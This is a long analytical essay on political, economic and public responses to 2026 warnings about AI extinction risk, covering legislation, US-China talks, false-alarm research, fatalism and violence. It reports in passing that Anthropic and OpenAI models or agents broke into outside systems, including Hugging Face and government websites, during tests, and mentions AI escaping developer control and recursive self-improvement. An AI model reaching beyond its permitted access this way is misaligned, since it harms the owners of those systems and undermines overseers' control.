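In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

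The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it strange that a junior researcher caused such a stir by repeating what famous people had been saying for years. He suggests that the posts may have been the last straw for people already uneasy about AI. Circumstances had also changed since the earlier warnings. In 2025 *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had given far more detailed warnings, and the federal government had continued to promote rapid AI development. By September 2026 people could connect the warning to an actual break-in. The day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed the fourth case in which its models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

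But without years of warnings about disobedient machines, officials might have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure. People used the warnings to interpret the incidents, which in turn made the warnings easier to believe. We can't say how much of the response either would have produced alone.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay that asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators inside access to Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and said he would match the promise. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments. Four customers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke competition law. Whether or not their claim has merit, the risk of such lawsuits is an obstacle to restraint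 that warnings cannot remove.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Incidents seem to have influenced the company more than warnings did. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of tests in order to keep releases on schedule. The company paused training only after its agents had got into outside systems, including American and Australian government websites.

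### What Trump offered instead of a slowdown

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" that month. On 19 September he blamed Democrats for the rising concern and promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Republican senators blocked attempts to hurry two AI safety bills through the Senate.

Ten days later, however, he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company. They agreed to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Huang signed eight months after complaining about pessimism. The warnings and incidents together had moved the White House from dismissing the problem to asking companies to police themselves through a voluntary accord.

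In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Lau and colleagues also report that the Federal Trade Commission demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about security incidents. Three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with such incidents, including limits on agents' access to tools and networks. These measures address recent problems at the laboratories, and none of them would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

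### The reasons that officials gave

Politicians' explanations for their policies help separate the influence of warnings from that of events, though politicians may choose the explanation that sounds best. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) report what several of them said.

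| Politician | Proposal or policy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Company heads acknowledge that they are losing control |
| Representative Greg Casar | The same bill | No other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk |
| Representative Ro Khanna | An agreement with China on inspections and safety standards | Americans are deeply concerned about the risks |
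| Senator Elizabeth Warren | Laws to regulate technology companies | Jensen Huang's conduct shows that he cannot be trusted |
| Donald Trump | No slowdown | Whoever wins superintelligence wins, and America is ahead of China |

Sanders comes closest to citing the warnings themselves. In December he said it was insane to keep building something that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say we cannot control", and he compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic. But the company heads he referred to had spent the summer disclosing real failures, so even his reason is partly based on those failures.

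Warren's reason had nothing to do with extinction, so warnings of catastrophe don't explain every AI law of this period.

Dates can also show that an event did not prompt a policy. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up ways to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Coxon resigned within days of the signing, but his resignation can't have prompted the legislature to pass the laws, because it finishes its work at the end of August. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits and allow the government to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It dates from June, so its sponsors could not have been reacting to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

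The content of later proposals also gives some clues. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want victims of hacking by AI agents to be able to sue, which looks like a response to the summer's breaches. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Coxon's post warned of that danger, and none of the breaches he could have had in mind depended on it. Virginia's governor named the same danger in an order on cyber threats. According to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), her order also requires a tabletop exercise at least once a year, in which officials will rehearse a crisis they have not yet faced.

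### After the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll combined the two subjects, so we can't tell how many voters feared extinction and how many were angry about their electricity bills.

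Local votes suggest that utility bills mattered a great deal. Voters passed dozens of measures restricting data centres: more than 40 according to the law firm, and about 33 according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Landes reports that people were mainly worried about utility costs, noise and strain on infrastructure. Campaigners against superintelligence may gain allies from this anger, but a quieter data centre with its own power station could satisfy those allies.

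By December, advocates of regulation were more hopeful than a year earlier. More than two dozen members of the House had joined a new cross-party group on AI safety, which plans to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. A campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s began calling for a halt to all frontier AI development. But AP found no consensus on what a final bill should contain, and the Sanders–Casar ban remained in committee. Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

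Companies that warn of catastrophe can also argue for weaker rules than their warnings seem to require. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government would have to ask a court to block a dangerous model. The court could do so only if the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Safety campaigners objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order. Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds. If Coxon's warning is right, it might be too late for a court to help by the time anyone could prove that a superintelligence posed an imminent risk.

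### Talks with China

In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* links the talks to OpenAI's breaches and quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not attacking. A hotline would help them do that even if nobody believed in superintelligence.

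The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump said that AI was almost entirely good but needed care, and that America would not allow any "globalist" regulation to stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced the main result, an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

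Bessent added that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Nothing announced in Shenzhen limits how fast either country develops AI. But the talks are evidence against the claim that alarm about AI can only drive rivals apart. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump felt free to hold the talks because he was confident that America was ahead. If so, a scenario that convinced him China was catching up might have made the talks less likely, even if it also gave a frightening account of AI.

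That September, 20 other governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Two days after Amodei's essay, Lennard wrote that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the known harms of AI. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. Experiments found little sign that such talk distracts individual readers from known harms, but they left open whether it distracts institutions.

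California provides a test of whether alarm about extinction keeps legislators from acting on present harms, since its legislature dealt with both in the same weeks. Besides the two laws on evaluators and auditors, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's safety online in September 2026, then seven on data centres' use of energy and water. On 30 September he signed 13 more on AI, one of which stops employers from leaving dismissals to AI alone. He vetoed several other bills that trade unions wanted, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers. The laws on present harms still outnumbered those on frontier models by a wide margin, though there might have been even more of them without the alarm about extinction.

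In Congress, too, legislation addressing a present harm had got further than any bill on frontier safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. The September warnings also don't seem to have distracted voters from data centres, since they approved the local measures in November.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concludes that AI ethics organisations continued to raise money after the 2023 warnings. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous large grant had been $570,000 over five years. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public.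 A few grants can't show what the foundations would have given without the warnings, and grant decisions often take months, but there was no sudden loss of money.

There is strong evidence that extinction did not dominate news coverage of AI, though media attention might be the easiest thing for it to capture. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to identify 47,731 negative effects of AI in 16,312 English-language articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, behind social harms, legal and rights issues, harmful content and effects on thinking, and ahead of only the environment. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, starts from a different impression, that much coverage since ChatGPT had focused on long-term risks. The ranking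 is weaker evidence about whether warnings of extinction displaced other concerns, because it covers the whole period rather than comparing coverage before and after the warnings. It also counts a front-page interview and a passing mention equally.

Some institutions narrowed their agendas. Three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit concerned catastrophic dangers, and one concerned democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that an international summit should deal with international dangers and leave the rest to existing bodies. A clearer case came in February 2025, when the British government announced that its renamed AI Security Institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute's new priorities included crime and cyberattacks, and the change came when talk of extinction was going out of fashion.

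A more serious threat to laws on present harms could come from pre-emption, when a federal law overrides state ones. States have passed most of the American rules on chatbots, deepfakes and automated hiring. If Congress agreed to regulate catastrophic risk only in exchange for a single national standard for companies, and that standard cancelled the state rules, people would have lost existing protections because of concern about extinction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would avoid much of this problem by overriding only state AI laws that are less strict than the Act. In December, lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones at all.

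## Trust, fatalism and other public responses to AI warnings

Laws on AI need lasting public support, and critics think repeated warnings could erode it. People might stop believing the warnings, give up hope or, in rare cases, turn to violence. Researchers know most about the loss of belief, because weather forecasters have worried about it for decades.

### What false alarms do to weather warnings

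About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in force. Forecasters fear a "cry-wolf effect", in which people who have heard too many false alarms ignore a real warning.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested this on 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants received 500 points, saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, and decided how much to pay for protection. For the first nine seasons, some saw accurate forecasts, in which about 28 per cent of warnings were expected to be false. Others saw forecasts that either exaggerated the danger, so that about 57 per cent of warnings were false, or often missed extreme weather. In the tenth season everyone saw an accurate forecast.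 The table shows how many points they were then willing to pay.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed alarms | 349 | 202 |

Doubling the share of false alarms reduced spending after a warning by about 8 per cent. Participants who had seen many false alarms still spent far more after a warning than without one. The effect did not fade during the game, which took only about ten minutes. False alarms in the first three seasons mattered about as much as those in the last three. Missed alarms made people more cautious.

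LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads on nights when they might freeze, with advice from a computer that often gave false alarms. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and slightly lowering the rate did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. But when participants were told the probability of frost, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

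Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues questioned households within a month of severe weather. Where a county's official false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household had done anything to protect itself were about 18 per cent lower. But people's own impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did, and nearly two-thirds thought false alarms were rare in their area. If false alarms did make people less careful, this happened without people noticing how common the false alarms were. Counties may differ in ways the study did not measure, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

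Lim et al. (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the official false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they took shelter or made other preparations. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38 per cent said they would second-guess it. Respondents may have overstated their caution, but they also reported more relief and gratitude than anger when a tornado did not arrive, which doesn't seem to fit the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

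In the same surveys, 55 per cent said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting. Nautilus describes this reaction in Carnation, a town with a faulty evacuation siren, where one woman said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting could kill her in a flood, but someone who hears that AI may become dangerous within a few years has time to check, and the public may be better off if it checks AI forecasters' claims.

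Warnings can also lose their effect when the danger is real. *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine* reports that civilians responded least to alerts when they had lived under a long state of emergency. It estimates that responding to the alerts prevented many casualties, and that 8 to 15 per cent of the casualties in later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. More accurate alerts would not fix this kind of fatigue, but the researchers found that targeted government messages about the risk could increase responsiveness.

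These studies suggest that false alarms reduce compliance, probably modestly, and that the total collapse of trust in Aesop's story is unusual. But they concern familiar dangers and official agencies. Most people in tornado country know that tornadoes exist, so a false alarm makes them trust the forecaster somewhat less but doesn't make them doubt the danger. By contrast, many people are not yet convinced that AI could kill them.

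### When the forecast date moves

A tornado warning usually expires within about an hour, and everyone can then see whether it was right. *AI 2027* could not be proved wrong that way before 2027 began. By then its forecasts had been revised several times, and critics treated the revisions as if the alarm had already proved false.

When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2028. He had considered 2027 the most likely single year. That November he wrote on X that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of December the group published a new model in which programming became fully automated several years later than in its old model. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates more than a year earlier, after AI programming tools improved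 faster than they expected.

Critics seized on the delay. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan argued that a scenario called *AI 2027* needed a new name if its authors now expected 2030. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that a leading expert now gave a later date for humanity's possible destruction. AI Futures Project replied that several newspapers had misreported its views. It said it had never claimed to know the year, and still believed that superintelligence might arrive soon enough that people should prepare now.

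The authors' logic is right, since a forecaster who gives the most likely year a 20 per cent chance should expect to be wrong about it four times in five. But they named their scenario after a year, which encourages people to read it as a yes-or-no prediction, and far more people saw the title than read the passages about uncertainty. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* warns that compliance erodes most when people take alerts for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire services do with fire-danger ratings.

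The group deserves credit for publishing revisions in both directions. Someone who only wanted to keep people frightened would have had little reason to announce the later dates. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends such openness because it can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source. Nobody seems to have measured whether the revisions changed readers' trust in *AI 2027*, so Krishnan's complaint shows how an opponent used them but little about how the public responded.

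However open a forecaster of extinction is, her record can contain only misses, since nobody would be left to record a hit. A tornado forecaster who is right one time in four, by comparison, builds up a record of real tornadoes that people remember. The extinction forecaster can still earn trust by predicting smaller events that would come first. If she says that AI agents will start breaking into other companies' computers before they become capable of anything worse, people can check. This makes a scenario with dated intermediate steps useful, even though each step gives critics something to hold against it.

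### Whether the warnings are advertisements

Other people distrust AI companies' warnings because the warnings look like boasting. In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused the companies of "doom trolling", referring to a recent Anthropic report on AI systems that help to build their successors. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

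Newport thinks that if AI companies believe their products might destroy humanity, they should stop at once and devote all their resources to stopping everyone else. If they don't believe it, he thinks they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The companies usually answer that less careful rivals would carry on without them. But Newport wants them to work on stopping those rivals too, so the disagreement is about whether a company could do more to stop them by continuing or by closing its laboratory. A company with a leading model has money, expertise and access to presidents, while one that had closed its laboratory would have a much stronger claim to be sincere. Nobody knows which would slow rivals more, and the companies obviously stand to gain from their own answer.

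The comparison with Ford can also be used to defend AI warnings. The imaginary announcement is outrageous because Ford goes on selling the trucks, but finding the fault and keeping quiet would have been worse. One of Newport's readers made a similar point in a comment, recalling that fossil fuel companies knew about the risks of their products in the 1970s and worked hard to conceal them. People who learned this decades later did not appreciate the companies' silence, even though it had avoided alarm.

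Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning about AI can be an advertisement whatever its author intended, because investors who put up hundreds of billions of dollars want to hear that the technology is immensely powerful. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he reasons, it can surely also handle office tasks such as email. He accepts that the danger may be real and that the people who warn of it may be sincere. His argument responds to Jacob Coxon, who insisted when he left Anthropic that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

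This charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it has to rest on the warnings' effects, and Serazio's own research gives a reason to doubt those effects. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that included empowerment and efficiency. In the examples he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Companies don't seem to use extinction to sell AI to customers. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, which would make the warnings poor advertising to the public.

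Warnings might still attract investors. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars flowed into AI after the pause letter of March 2023, but ChatGPT's success explains that money at least as well. AI shares fell during the alarm of September 2026, the opposite of what we would expect if warnings attracted investors. A better test would be to show randomly chosen investors a company's plans with and without its warnings of catastrophe, and ask what they would pay for the shares.

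Even critics of the rhetoric mostly agree that companies owe the public some disclosure, but deciding what to disclose is hard. If a company reports that an agent broke into a particular company's computers, outsiders can check the facts and demand a fix, whereas they can check little in a statement that AI might kill everyone by 2030. The suspicion that warnings are marketing therefore fits such forecasts better than it fits incident reports. In Roniger's experiment, readers found the hopeful article more credible than the frightening one.

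Trust in AI companies was low before the alarms of 2026. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But trust does not seem to have collapsed under the earlier warnings. Bentley University and Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, although the question covered all businesses that use AI, not just AI laboratories.

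### Whether pessimists give up

A 2026 survey suggests that people who expect the worst from AI are more interested in doing something about it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings of catastrophe made people fatalistic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports the survey, which took a representative sample of 1,330 American adults in February and March. Respondents said what effect they thought AI would have on the country over the next ten years and whether the government had done enough to regulate it.

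| Expected effect of AI on the United States | Say the government has done too little |
|---|---|
| Very negative | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% |
| Very positive | 43% |

The most optimistic group had only about 90 people, so its figure could be off by about ten points, but the gap between 43 and 83 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that pessimists have not lost interest in policy. It is weaker evidence against fatalism, because a person can say that the government has done too little and also think it is now too late. People can also want regulation without acting on it, and the survey did not cover whether they had voted, donated or written to anyone because of AI. It also did not cover extinction, so many of the 22 per cent who expected a very negative effect may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

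No representative survey seems to have asked people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and then compared their answers with their political activity, savings or education. Even such a survey would be hard to interpret, because people who fear AI differ from those who don't in other ways. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano questioned 402 Americans in June 2023. Most rejected statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and lonelier and more neurotic people viewed AI more negatively. If people who expect a catastrophe saved less, their loneliness might explain it better than their forecasts. The answers are also more than three years old, and opinion has probably become more negative since.

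The nearest precedent concerns nuclear war. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans saved a smaller share of their income when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. People may have seen less point in saving for a future they might not live to enjoy, though inflation, taxes and much else changed over the same years.

Journalists have found people who behave like this. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he was not saving for retirement, because he did not expect the world to be around. Forbes reported that year on students who had left Harvard and MIT because of AI, some to work on making it safer. We can't tell from these anecdotes how common such decisions are, since reporters look for striking cases.

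They do show that pessimism and fatalism are different. Soares has given up on his pension but spends his working life trying to stop superintelligence, so he plainly thinks the outcome can still change. The students who left to work on safety gave up a degree because they thought so too. People can also be fatalistic without being pessimistic. One commenter on Newport's post wrote "guess I'm just along for the ride" but still had plans for a retirement account and model trains.

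Saving less can also be rational. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe before retirement at 10 per cent should value a pound in a pension about 10 per cent less than before, which is hardly a reason to empty the account. At 90 per cent, spending the money now begins to look sensible. People who do so because an exaggerated warning led them to overestimate the risk will be poor in old age, though this harm does nothing to bring about the catastrophe.

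### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence against a company head is the opposite of fatalism, since the attacker must think he can change something. Jordyn Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that in April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, and prosecutors charged him over the attack.

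Abrams reports that the suspect had earlier told journalists from the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". She also describes a manifesto that predicted humanity's destruction and listed AI executives to kill. If this account is right, fear of extinction was at least the reason he gave. It is much harder to know whether he would have found another cause without that fear.

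She argues that people who think the end is near will accept greater risks and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares AI doom to the apocalyptic beliefs of Islamic State and of white supremacists who hope to speed up the collapse of society. Her other example from the AI world is the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. None of those deaths resulted from an attack on an AI company, so the group is weak evidence about the effects of AI warnings.

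The mechanism is plausible, but it rarely leads to violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly a hundred million adults, almost all of whom live peacefully. Believing in an apocalypse can't be enough to make someone violent, though it might push a person who is already close to violence into it.

People's beliefs about whether catastrophe can be prevented peacefully may affect the risk of violence more than how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who thinks that AI will kill everyone, but that a treaty or a law could prevent it, can campaign for one, while someone who expects the same catastrophe and thinks politics is hopeless may conclude that only force is left. Campaigners who describe every peaceful remedy as useless could therefore be more likely to encourage violence than those who only give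 a high probability of doom. This would fit the health research on efficacy, but no experiment has tested it, and an ethical one would be difficult to design.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, condemned the attack. It confirmed that the suspect had posted on its public chat server, but said he had no role in the organisation. Such groups also have a practical argument against violence. They want governments to stop every laboratory at once. Hurting one executive would not stop any of them, and it would help opponents treat all critics of AI as dangerous.

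Abrams calls it "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be transparent about the risks, but she wants public discussion to rest on facts rather than fear. That is sensible advice for a speaker who can separate the two. It doesn't help a researcher who has weighed the facts and found them frightening. Abrams's examples of apocalyptic talk also include Peter Thiel's lectures about a Luddite antichrist. Thiel fears the people who would hold technology back, so toning down warnings about AI would remove only part of the rhetoric that worries her.

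One attack can show that a violent person may adopt the language of AI doom, but not how much the warnings raise the chance of violence, because we don't know how many attacks would have happened without them. Historians of terrorism have the same difficulty with Ted Kaczynski, who spent nearly twenty years sending bombs to people he associated with modern technology, long before most people had heard of superintelligence.

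### A fictional crisis and the stock market

Share prices are a quicker test of whether a fictional future can change real decisions. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an imaginary memo dated June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed, more than 10 per cent of Americans are unemployed, and share prices have fallen by over a third from their peak. The introduction called it a scenario, not a prediction.

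On Monday the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1 per cent. American Express and DoorDash, which the memo had described as victims of AI, each fell by about 7 per cent. Many newspapers blamed the memo.

Investors also had other concerns that day. The Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's tariffs on the Friday before, and he had announced a new global tariff of 15 per cent over the weekend. IBM fell by 13 per cent, but Anthropic had just announced that Claude could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many of IBM's customers rely on. The S&P 500 rose by about 0.8 per cent on Tuesday and recovered most of its loss.

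The fall in the index is therefore weak evidence that the memo moved share prices. The fall in the companies it named is better evidence, because tariffs don't obviously explain why a food delivery firm and a credit card company did so much worse than the market. Even so, investors had already been selling shares in companies that AI might displace for several weeks, and they may have used the memo to choose which to sell next.

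A trader could also have sold without believing the memo. If he expected other people to panic, it made sense to sell before they did, much as an unsure depositor joins a bank run. The memo predicted a fall in share prices and may have caused a small one, so for a day it was close to a self-fulfilling prophecy. But when a share becomes too cheap, investors have a reason to buy it, which can reverse the panic. No similar group of investors profits from restoring the safety tests that a laboratory cuts because it has read about a faster rival.
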